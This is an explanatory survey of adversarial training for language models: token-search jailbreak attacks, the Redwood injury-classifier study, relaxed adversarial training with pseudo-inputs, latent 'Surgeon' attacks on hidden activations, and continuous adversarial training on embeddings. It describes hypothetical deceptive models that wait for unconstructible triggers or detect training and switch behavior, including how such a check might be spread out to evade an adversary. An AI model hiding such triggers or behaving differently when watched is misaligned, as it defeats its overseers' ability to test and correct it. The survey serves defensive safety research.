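# Adversarial Training on Embeddings and Hidden Activations in Place of Input Search

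## Searching for bad inputs and why text makes it hard

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable. An adversary, either a person or an algorithm, looks for cases in which the model behaves badly, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, after finding that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Developers now also use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. For these models, the bad case is usually a prompt. It might be a request worded so that the model gives help its developers trained it to refuse, or an innocent-looking passage that happens to trigger behavior nobody intended.

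Input search means looking for actual inputs that make a model fail. It works well on images but badly on text because of how text enters the model. This is a large part of why some researchers now let the adversary change the numbers a language model computes internally instead of the words it receives.

### A search inside a training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

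$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input drawn from the data D, y is the correct answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input, chosen from the set S of permitted perturbations. For each example, the adversary picks the δ that raises the loss the most (the inner max), and the developer adjusts θ to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible (the outer min).

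For images, S is usually a small box around the original picture, within which no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The formula is attractive because a low loss at the true maximum guarantees that no permitted change fools the model. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so in practice a search approximates it, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that search.

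The standard search is projected gradient descent. It relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for an image is a list with one entry per pixel, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
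3. Move every pixel a small distance α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the box back to its edge (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

After a few dozen rounds at most, the developer trains on the resulting image, updating θ in the usual way. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the search finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

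They also had evidence that the inner search came close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that there could still be isolated, much worse points that following gradients would not find. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while their adversarially trained network kept 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried. Adversarial training was less successful on small color photographs, where accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, so even with a good search it only partly solved the problem for images.

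### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The kettle is", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. The tokenizer might produce three tokens here, one per word, but it would split a rarer word into several. Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and the model receives only the entry's number.

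The model then looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. All the computation after this step is arithmetic on vectors.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the embedding at each token position becomes the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. Some updates carry information between positions, so the vector at "is" comes to reflect that the sentence is about a kettle. Others transform each position on its own. The vectors at these intermediate layers are the model's hidden activations, or latent states. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, which might include a high one for "boiling".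 The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An adversary could intervene at several points along this path. Any user can change the tokens. Someone with access to the model's internals can also leave the tokens alone and change the embeddings, or the residual stream at some layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) treats the embeddings as the first latent state in the network. This is convenient because everything after the table lookup is then a single chain of vectors that an adversary could change.

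### Why the gradient does not reach the words

Every operation after the lookup is smooth enough to have a useful gradient, so one can compute how the model's output would change if the embedding of "kettle" moved slightly in any direction. But that small move usually can't be turned into text, because token embeddings are isolated points and a small step from one nearly always lands on a point that matches no token. An image is still valid when a pixel gets one percent brighter, but there is no token one percent of the way from "kettle" to "saucepan".

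The gradient can still help guide the search. For each position in the prompt, it gives a linear estimate of how the loss would change if another token were put there. But such estimates are reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, a 2024 paper on speeding up token search, describes the gradient as "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. Measuring a swap's actual effect requires making it and running the model.

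There are a great many swaps to try. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put vocabularies at roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Take 100,000, and suppose the adversary may only add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. The number of possible additions is

$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

There are 20 × 100,000 ways to swap just one of those 20 tokens, so checking them all would take two million runs of the model.

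The best-known token search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs far fewer model runs. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used 256 candidates a round for 1,000 rounds, which is 256,000 runs to produce one adversarial string. Later work has reduced the compute without changing the scheme. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, but it still chooses each swap by running the model on the candidates.

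This is tolerable for someone attacking a model once, but adversarial training needs new attacks as the model changes. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built a training method called R2D2 around a shortened token search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 still needs about 2,565 forward passes per adversarial example and about 166 million for the whole run. One update of the model's weights took 26 minutes on a single processor, compared with about three seconds when the attack changed embeddings instead of tokens.

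The computation that search requires would matter less if search reliably found the worst inputs, as it seems to on images, but on text it does not. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critical survey of the field, judges discrete search to be close to random search in efficiency. It also notes that people still find better attacks on language models than algorithms do, whereas algorithms overtook people on image classifiers long ago. Measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues also suggest that token search is inefficient. On a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, token search needed about 17 times as much computation to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests as an attack that cycled through eight ready-made disguises. They allowed each attack only ten steps, which puts token search at a disadvantage because it usually runs for hundreds, but the difference would still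 matter to an attacker paying for computation.

Text also lacks an obvious S. The box makes sense for images because if a picture of a cat is altered until it shows a dog, the classifier is right to call it a dog. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so, as Rando and colleagues point out, there is no natural boundary around the prompts an adversary may try. The search therefore has to cover more or less all text.

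These weaknesses also affect training, because if a developer uses a weak search for the inner max, a low adversarial loss may show only that the model held up against the inputs the search found. Testing has the same problem, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues on these grounds that current automated attacks probably make models look more robust than they are.

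### People as the adversary

If people are better at this than algorithms, one option is to hire people, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research did for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a language model that added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts of fan fiction. They then trained a second model, a classifier, to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier stood in for a catastrophe. The adversary had no perturbation budget and could use any text, provided human labelers agreed that somebody got hurt.

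The attacks came in three rounds, with retraining after each. Contractors first wrote examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3 then paraphrased the examples that had worked. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and listed replacements ranked by how much they lowered the score. This was in effect a token search in which a person made sure the passage still described an injury.

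Adversarial training about doubled the average time needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it (the confidence interval for the last figure is 31 to 67). Performance on ordinary data did not measurably change. Of 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier, with or without adversarial training, missed two or three of them, too few to rule out a real improvement or decline. The examples that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so they were mostly old failures that remained after three rounds of attack.

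Redwood soon became less positive about the study. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reported that a staff member had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage with an obvious, gruesome death, to which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples, which would do little for failures written in other styles. It also regretted the upbeat tone of its first announcement. The team did not consider the method refuted, and it had some grounds for this. The models were small, the contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, and the team had retrained only once during the final round of attacks, so a better-run version might have done better. Still, the study shows that a model can improve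 against the attacks used in its training and continue to fail badly on nearby inputs. Later work on internal perturbations is meant to close that gap.

### Expensive inputs and inputs nobody can make

Some bad inputs are hard to find only because the search takes a lot of work. The gruesome passage took 40 minutes of skilled work. The Redwood paper gives a more extreme example, which Filan quotes in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview with the study's lead author. In it, a model misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit fingerprint of the text, begins with 80 zeros. About one input in 2^80, or roughly 10^24, qualifies. The gradient doesn't help, because the hash gives no sign that an input is close to qualifying. But anyone can check a candidate, and with enough computing power someone will eventually find one that works.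 Faster search, cheaper hardware and more skilled attackers all make such inputs easier to find.

There are other bad inputs that nobody can yet construct. A model might misbehave only on seeing next year's news, or only on seeing the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number of the kind that protects online banking. Inputs that are impossible to construct now may become possible later. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number, and *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency was reviewing an unconfirmed claim about the 2,048-bit case at the end of November. But a developer has to train the model before the input exists. Ordinary adversarial training then fails at the inner step because the adversary has no input to supply, unless it is allowed to supply something else.

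## Relaxing the search so that the adversary need not produce an input

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 and 2019 that the adversary could supply something easier to find than an input. It might describe a kind of situation in which the model would misbehave, or change part of the model's internal computation. Evan Hubinger later developed the first approach, and Adam Jermyn the second. Both had to decide how much freedom to give an adversary that need not produce an input.

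### Verification as a search with more attacks allowed

Christiano's 2018 proposal targeted rare, catastrophic failures. He wanted to rule out what he called malign failures, in which the model stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all benign failures, in which a model performs badly in an unfamiliar situation. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* similarly argues against requiring perfect reliability, since people are not robust to every kind of mistake either. It is more sensible, in Shah's view, to ask that an AI system always try to do what its overseers want. A narrower goal also makes it more plausible that a model could withstand a very strong adversary.

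An adversary that has to find inputs will miss some malign failures. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A search lasting a day would then find 16 failures, and a search lasting a year only 24. A deployed model encounters far more situations than any developer can test, so it would fail in ways that the search missed.

Verification is the attempt to prove that no input makes the model misbehave. Christiano borrowed terms from optimization, calling the adversary's search for a bad input the primal problem and the attempt to show that none exists the dual problem. The most direct proof would check the model on every possible input, but it would be exponentially long. Christiano observed that a proof can be much shorter if it covers a larger and simpler set of cases that includes the real ones. This amounts to giving the adversary extra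 attacks, and if it still fails, it would also have failed with real inputs alone.

Suppose a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1, copies it into two hidden values a and b, and outputs a − b, which is always 0. A simple verifier might use only the fact that a and b each lie between −1 and 1 to bound the output between −2 and 2. This bound is easy to compute and covers every input, but it ignores that a and b are always equal. In effect, the verifier lets an adversary set a to 1 and b to −1, which no input can do. If any output above 1 counts as a failure, the proof fails even though the network is safe.

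Practical verifiers discard less. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) describes the dominant approach, in which the verifier encloses each of the network's nonlinear functions between two linear ones and carries the resulting bounds from layer to layer. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) explains that the same kind of false alarm can still occur, because a popular linear relaxation can be loose enough to include unsafe outputs even when every output the network can produce is safe. The verifier then cannot certify a network that is in fact robust. Tighter relaxations reduce the problem by including fewer outputs the network cannot produce.

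Christiano thought powerful AI systems would be hard to verify this way because the models are too complex and nobody can write a formal specification of catastrophic behavior. He suggested a looser version that would not need the specification. A developer would start with a checker that recognizes catastrophes, extend it to judge the extra attacks as well, and then train an adversary against it. If the adversary found nothing, this would be statistical evidence of safety rather than proof.

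One of the extra attacks he listed was giving the adversary direct control over some of the model's internal computation. He added that the adversary would need limits. It should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but with too much power it could trivially cause a catastrophic failure.

### A trigger that nobody can construct

The following year, Christiano gave an example in which input search fails no matter how much the adversary knows about the model. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, published as a factoring challenge. Suppose a model checks every input for those primes, which takes a single multiplication, and behaves badly only if it finds them. An adversary could understand this design completely and still be unable to write the input that triggers the bad behavior, because that would require factoring the number. But someone might publish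 the factors after the model is in use, and the model would then misbehave when it received them.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) extends the example to any condition that is easier to recognize than to bring about. A model might wait for evidence that the year is 2030, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis was a harder case in 2019 than RSA-2048 because mathematicians knew that RSA-2048 had factors but not whether the hypothesis had a proof, so an adversary could not even show that a triggering input existed.

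Ordinary testing gives little protection against such a model. Hubinger calculated what a clean test record is worth in the best case, when each use of the model is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the model has behaved acceptably n times, and the tester began with no view about its failure rate (a uniform prior), the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

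After a million clean tests, the risk of failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses and about 50% over the next million. Even these figures assume that deployment is statistically the same as testing. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date, or once a certain factorization is published, violates that assumption.

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary offer a pseudo-input, a description that stands in for the input. For the RSA model, this could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer would then judge whether the model would misbehave on an input fitting the description. Somebody who understood the model's internals could judge this without knowing the factors.

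He required that any such scheme keep it reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and make it easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that causes unacceptable behavior if one exists. These requirements conflict, because a wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. "An input that contains X" is a fair description. But if the adversary may offer "a distribution over inputs that would cause the model to want to kill everyone", no model can pass, because the description assumes that the model fails.

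### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger turned this into something a developer could in principle add to a training loss. Let M be the model, and let Amp(M) be a more capable overseer built from it, for instance a person who can consult M while working. The overseer has two jobs. As the adversary, Adv(M), it names a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably. As the checker, C, it decides whether M really is unacceptable on that pseudo-input, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty is then

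$$L_M = C(M,\, \mathrm{Adv}(M))$$

"Unacceptable" is much narrower here than "wrong". An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting.

Hubinger saw two weaknesses in this version. It needs a rule to exclude unfair descriptions, and such a rule might be hard to state naturally. It also treats every pseudo-input alike, although a developer should care more about situations that are likely to come up. He therefore redefined a pseudo-input as a condition α that any given input x either meets or does not, and weighted it by probability:

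$$P(C(M,x)) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x))$$

All the probabilities are over inputs x that the model will receive in deployment, and C(M, x) now means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The first factor on the right is the chance that an input meets the condition, and the second is the chance that the model misbehaves on an input that does. If one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model always misbehaves on those inputs, the product is one in a million. The training penalty is this product for the α the adversary proposes, and the overseer estimates both factors.

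The weighting removes the need to ban unfair descriptions. An adversary may now propose "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", because for a safe model the probability of receiving such an input is close to zero, and so is the penalty. But with this description, the overseer must do all the work of finding out whether any such inputs exist. Hubinger acknowledged that this work must be done either in choosing an informative α or in estimating the probabilities.

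The formula can also underestimate the risk. By the definition of conditional probability, the product on the right is the probability that an input both meets α and causes a failure. This equals the total probability of failure only if α covers every failure, and is otherwise lower. (Hubinger stated a stricter condition, that α must pick out exactly the failing inputs, but covering them is enough.) If a model has a hundred unrelated triggers, each present in one input in a million, an adversary that can describe only one trigger at a time will report one hundredth of the actual risk.

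Estimating the second factor is difficult for the inputs that matter most, since the overseer cannot generate examples containing the factors of RSA-2048 and observe how M behaves on them. Hubinger had some reasons to think the estimate might still be possible. A condition that M cannot test for should not affect M's behavior, so the overseer can ignore it. An overseer built from M should also know about every condition that M knows how to test for. Finally, the overseer can start out uncertain and withhold approval until it understands the model's workings well enough to rule out failure, so it does not have to prove that a bad model is bad.

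The same caution leads to the condition Hubinger considered most critical, that some model must be good, competitive, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is good. He concluded that the approach has little chance of working without methods for understanding a model's internals. Related research tries to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic behavior directly. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, current estimates depend on finding inputs that cause such behavior, in a space too large to search thoroughly.

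### Jermyn's Surgeon

In 2022 Jermyn proposed an adversary that doesn't have to produce inputs or descriptions of them. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. While the Agent processes an ordinary prompt, the Surgeon tries to make it behave badly by changing its hidden activations, for example by adding 5 to the value of one neuron. The developer then trains the Agent to behave well despite the changes. Jermyn named this latent adversarial training and presented it as a form of relaxed adversarial training.

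The RSA model shows why relaxing the search is attractive. To misbehave at the right moment, the model has to check every input for the factors, including its training inputs. A value somewhere inside it records the result, and on every training input this value means "not found". The Surgeon only has to find the value and change it to "found", which requires neither the factors nor a description of the trigger.

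Christiano had made a more general argument for a similar conclusion in 2018. He argued that training makes a model competent only at things it does during training, so a malign failure, which by definition is competent, must rely on machinery that already runs on ordinary inputs. If this is right, an adversary inside the model can redirect existing machinery without building anything new. *Where did D go*, a commentary on the Alignment Research Center's research program, also argues that a developer who cannot reliably trigger a mechanism has to act on the mechanism itself to remove it. The remedy it suggests is closer to editing the model's weights, whereas Jermyn's Surgeon edits only temporary activations and training then changes the weights.

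The Surgeon could choose its changes by following the gradient of the Agent's loss with respect to each activation, or by trying random changes and keeping the most damaging ones. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program, because one as sophisticated as the Agent might have unintended goals.

He thought the method would work too well unless the Surgeon had limits. Suppose the aim is that a language model should never write the word "kill". A Surgeon with access to the final layer can always push the activations there toward the tokens that spell the word, and this reveals nothing about whether the model is dangerous. Jermyn proposed three restrictions:

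- The Surgeon may not touch the last few layers.
- It may change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%.
- It may change each of them only by a limited amount.

He expected researchers to find suitable values for the limits by experimenting on small models, and suggested loosening them as the Agent became more robust. A Surgeon with too much freedom would be easy to notice, because the Agent would keep failing however long it trained. But if the limits are too tight, researchers get no such warning, because the Surgeon finds nothing, just as it would with a safe model.

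The proposal also assumes that the model contains something like a switch. Jermyn had a "weak suspicion" that a model in the early stages of becoming deceptive would have a part that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. A model could instead spread the check across many activations, or scramble it, so that no modest change to the activations has the same effect as the real trigger. Jermyn therefore thought the training had to begin before a model learned to deceive.

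### What makes a latent search a relaxation

Whether the Surgeon's failure to find anything is reassuring depends on which states it could reach. Let h(x) be the latent state that input x produces at the layer under attack. This has to include the residual stream at every token position, since later layers read all of it. The reachable states are

$$R = \{\, h(x) : x \text{ is a permitted input} \,\}$$

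Let P be the set of states the adversary may choose. The latent search is a relaxation of input search, in the strict sense, if every reachable state is also available to the adversary, or R ⊆ P. Write L(s) for the loss when the remaining layers run from state s. For behavior that is bad whatever the prompt,

$$\max_{s \in P} L(s) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in R} L(s)$$

The right-hand side is the worst result any real input can produce. If no state in P causes a failure, no input does. The reverse does not hold, because a state that causes a failure may lie in P but outside R. In the toy network, for example, no input could set a to 1 and b to −1. Even when P contains all of R, the guarantee requires the true maximum over P, which a gradient search may miss.

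The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to let P be the whole space of possible vectors, which contains R, but then the adversary always wins. Any model that can write a word has some internal state that makes it write that word, so only a model that cannot write the word is immune. Keeping the adversary out of the last layers does not fix this by itself. A useful model should be able to write "kill" when it summarizes a crime report, and an unrestricted adversary could copy the middle-layer state from that task into a conversation about gardening. Training against such an adversary violates Christiano's requirement that good behavior remain reasonably easy for the model.

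The usual alternative is to start from the states that the training prompts produce and let the adversary move each one by a distance of at most ε. If the training prompts are x₁ to xₙ, this gives

$$P_\varepsilon = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{\, s : \lVert s - h(x_i) \rVert \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

which is a collection of balls of radius ε. A model can learn to behave well throughout small balls. But P_ε contains R only if every permitted input, including every input with a trigger in it, produces a state within ε of one that some training prompt produces. There is no general reason to expect this, and for small ε much of R will lie outside. Jermyn's 10% rule has the same effect, since swapping one prompt for a very different one usually changes nearly all the activations.

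A search inside small balls therefore includes some states that no input can produce and leaves out others that real inputs do produce, so it is not strictly a relaxation of input search. If the search finds no failure, that result covers at most the inputs whose states fall within the balls. This violates Christiano's other requirement, that the adversary be able to find a failure if there is one. Increasing ε brings in more of R but also more states that no text can produce, and with a large enough ε the adversary is unrestricted again.

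### A single hidden value

The dilemma appears even in a model with one hidden value h. Suppose h is 0 on every ordinary input and 10 on an input with a trigger, and the model misbehaves whenever h is above 5. The developer has only ordinary inputs, so the adversary starts from h = 0.

With ε = 3, the adversary can move h anywhere between −3 and 3. None of these values causes misbehavior, so the adversarial loss is low and the developer has no misbehavior to train against, even though the trigger still works.

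With ε = 6, the adversary can raise h to 5.5 or 6 and make the model misbehave. It has found the failure without the trigger, as Jermyn intended, and the developer trains the model to behave well at those values. Ideally, the model would lose the bad behavior altogether. But training only penalizes bad behavior up to h = 6, so the model could instead move the threshold from 5 to 7. The adversary would then find no failures, and the training loss would be as low as if the behavior were gone. When the trigger arrived, h would go to 10 and the model would misbehave as before.

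With ε = 10, the adversary can reach both 0 and 10, the only values that inputs produce, so the search is a true relaxation. A model that behaves well everywhere from −10 to 10 cannot misbehave on the trigger. But the developer would have to know to choose 10, and all the available evidence comes from inputs on which h is 0.

Suppose instead that there is no trigger and that every input keeps h between 0 and 1. The model's threshold is still 5. An adversary with ε = 6 again finds misbehavior at h = 5.5, but this time it is a false alarm, because no user could cause it.

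| Budget | If a trigger sets h to 10 | If every input keeps h between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 | Finds nothing and misses a real failure | Finds nothing, correctly |
| ε = 6 | Finds the failure, but training may only move the threshold | False alarm |
| ε = 10 | Finds the failure, and successful training removes it | False alarm |

The adversary's results are the same in both columns. To tell which column applies, the developer has to know which values of h real inputs can produce, and the search inside the model does not show this.

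Training on a false alarm may be harmless, and it could even remove a bad disposition that a later change to the model would have exposed. But it can also damage something useful. For example, a model that predicts how a hostile opponent will act needs some internal representation of hostile plans. An adversary could perturb that representation until the model acts on the plans itself, and training against this might make the model worse at predicting opponents.

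### Distance and probability

Hubinger's penalty differs between the two columns. A latent finding can be restated as a pseudo-input, in this case "an input that raises h above 5". If one deployment input in a million contains the trigger, this condition has probability one in a million. The model always misbehaves when the condition holds, so the penalty is also one in a million. That is small, but a model that receives a billion inputs would encounter the trigger about a thousand times. If no input can raise h above 1, the condition has probability zero, so the penalty is zero. This removes the false alarm without limiting how far the adversary may move h.

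A norm bound has no such weighting. It includes all states within ε of a training prompt's state equally and excludes the rest, although distance in activation space need not match likelihood in deployment. In the example, h = 5.5 is closer to ordinary inputs than h = 10, but only h = 10 can occur. For the RSA model, the state that follows a published factorization might be far from anything seen in training and still be almost certain to occur eventually.

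The weighting depends on accurate probabilities, which sampling cannot provide for rare triggers. Someone who estimated the chance of seeing the factors of RSA-2048 by generating random numbers of the right length would get about one in 10^308, and the penalty would be close to zero. The realistic estimate is far higher because people are trying to factor such numbers and would publish the result. An overseer has to know this and also understand the model well enough to see what it would do with the factors. The overseer also has to remain trustworthy while being built from the model it is judging, which Hubinger treated as a separate unsolved problem.

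A program can enforce a norm bound without an overseer or a forecast of deployment. It shortens any perturbation that exceeds ε, much as the projection step does for images, which adds almost no computation to training. But the developer has to choose ε without knowing how far away the dangerous reachable states are, or whether there are any.

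## Attacks and training on word embeddings

Text can only put vectors from a language model's embedding table into its embedding layer, so anyone with a copy of the model can check whether a perturbed embedding matches a token. At most other layers, nobody can list the states that real inputs produce. Perturbed embeddings almost never match a token, but training on them has usually made models much harder to attack with text. The protection is good against strings of optimized tokens and much weaker against reworded requests.

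### Three continuous stand-ins for text

An adversary can give a model input vectors that aren't in its embedding table in three ways. A bounded perturbation keeps the tokens of an existing prompt and adds a small vector, no longer than ε, to each embedding. A soft prompt adds new positions to the prompt, say ten at the end, and fills them with whatever vectors work best for the attack. A token mixture fills a position with a weighted average of token embeddings, such as 60% "kettle" and 40% "saucepan". Looking up a token is equivalent to multiplying the embedding table by a list with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other token, and a mixture replaces that list with any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

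Soft prompts and token mixtures are relaxations of a search over the same number of tokens. An unbounded soft prompt can hold any vector, including any token's embedding, and a mixture becomes an ordinary token when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A bounded perturbation is a relaxation only if ε is large enough for it to reach every other token's embedding. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound, their embedding attack broke every model they tried, including those they had trained to resist it.

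Mixtures of token embeddings are mainly used to find text inputs. An optimizer can adjust the mixture's weights smoothly and push them toward a single token, as Simon Geisler and colleagues did in a 2024 attack. Bounded perturbations and soft prompts never have to become text, so they are easier to optimize, but only someone who can feed vectors directly into a model could use them to attack it.

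### Losing the attack by rounding

An attack that works with an optimized embedding can fail when the attacker replaces that embedding with the nearest token. Suppose, for example, that each embedding has two numbers instead of thousands, and the vocabulary has three tokens: "cup" at (0, 0), "mug" at (2, 0) and "jar" at (0, 2). The model gives an unwanted answer whenever both numbers exceed 0.5, so none of the three tokens triggers it.

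A gradient search that starts from "cup" can move to (0.6, 0.6) and get the unwanted answer. The same point is also a mixture of 40% "cup", 30% "mug" and 30% "jar". Its distances from the tokens are

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2}\approx 0.85 \text{ for "cup"}, \qquad \sqrt{1.4^2+0.6^2}\approx 1.52 \text{ for "mug" and "jar"}$$

Rounding therefore returns "cup", where the search began, and the attack is gone.

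Suppose the vocabulary also had a fourth token, "pan", at (3, 3), which triggers the unwanted answer. The embedding attack would no longer be a false alarm, because a real token could exploit the weakness. But "pan" is about 3.4 away from (0.6, 0.6), so rounding would still return "cup", which is useless to the attacker.

Rounding a bounded perturbation always restores the original prompt if every other token is more than 2ε away. This is probably usually true in practice. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 7.5% of the average token embedding length for their models with seven billion parameters. Longer prompts add to the difficulty because each position has its own rounding error and later layers combine these errors.

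An attacker needs text in the end, but a developer can skip the rounding and train on the vectors themselves.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues trained chatbots on adversarially perturbed word embeddings in 2024, using a method they called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Earlier researchers had perturbed the embeddings of BERT and similar text classifiers, mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks. CAT is meant to keep a chatbot refusing harmful requests under attack.

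Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ that goes along with it, and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Training proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the request.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on the embeddings, as on images, to make the harmful answer more likely while keeping each perturbation within ε.
3. With the final perturbation δ in place, adjust the model to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
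4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations without any perturbation.

The loss has one term for each of these aims. Writing f for the probability the model gives an answer, and x_u and y_u for an ordinary prompt and its answer, it is

$$\underbrace{-\log f(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log f(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

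averaged over the data, with a weight on each term. Whereas the attack on image classifiers accepts any error, this one aims for one particular harmful answer.

The away term has no minimum because a log-probability can fall without limit. In early runs, this term came to dominate the loss, and the model stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore made the toward and away terms nearly flat beyond a cut-off and trained on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

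They also proposed a variant called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀, which sees the request without the perturbation:

$$h = \log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful answer toward the safe one. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), so training doesn't push h beyond that value. For one of the paper's models, β was 0.25, so the target is 2. At that target, the odds of the safe answer against the harmful one are e² (about 7.4) times the odds in the original model.

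CAT and CAPO both need ten forward and ten backward passes to make an adversarial example. A full training run took 234,000 passes with CAT and 552,960 with CAPO. R2D2, which searches over tokens, took about 708 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO. The difference in cost is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on combining text attacks with embedding attacks, estimates that training a seven-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

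Training on perturbed embeddings did help against text attacks. On a small Gemma model, CAPO reduced the success rate of token search from 70% to 17.5%. The same loss without any perturbation reduced it by only 2.5 points, or one of the 40 requests tested, so the perturbations were responsible for nearly all the gain. The researchers also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token search. This correlation is limited evidence, because all the models were variants of the same Gemma model and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four.

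Results were worse against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the success rate of token search from 87.5% to 17.5%, but that of PAIR only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, PAIR's success rate was 40% after CAT and 0% after CAPO, so the choice of loss matters as well as the choice of perturbation.

### A theory based on linear regression

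Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model on vectors that no text produces, so it is not obvious why it should help against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026) give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a much simpler model than a chatbot and use linear regression in place of harmful requests.

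Each prompt in their setup contains N worked examples followed by a question. Each example pairs a vector x_i with its answer y_i = w·x_i, and the question is a new vector whose answer the model must predict. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer and none of the usual nonlinear steps. Fu and Wang added an embedding matrix W that multiplies each x_i before the attention layer.

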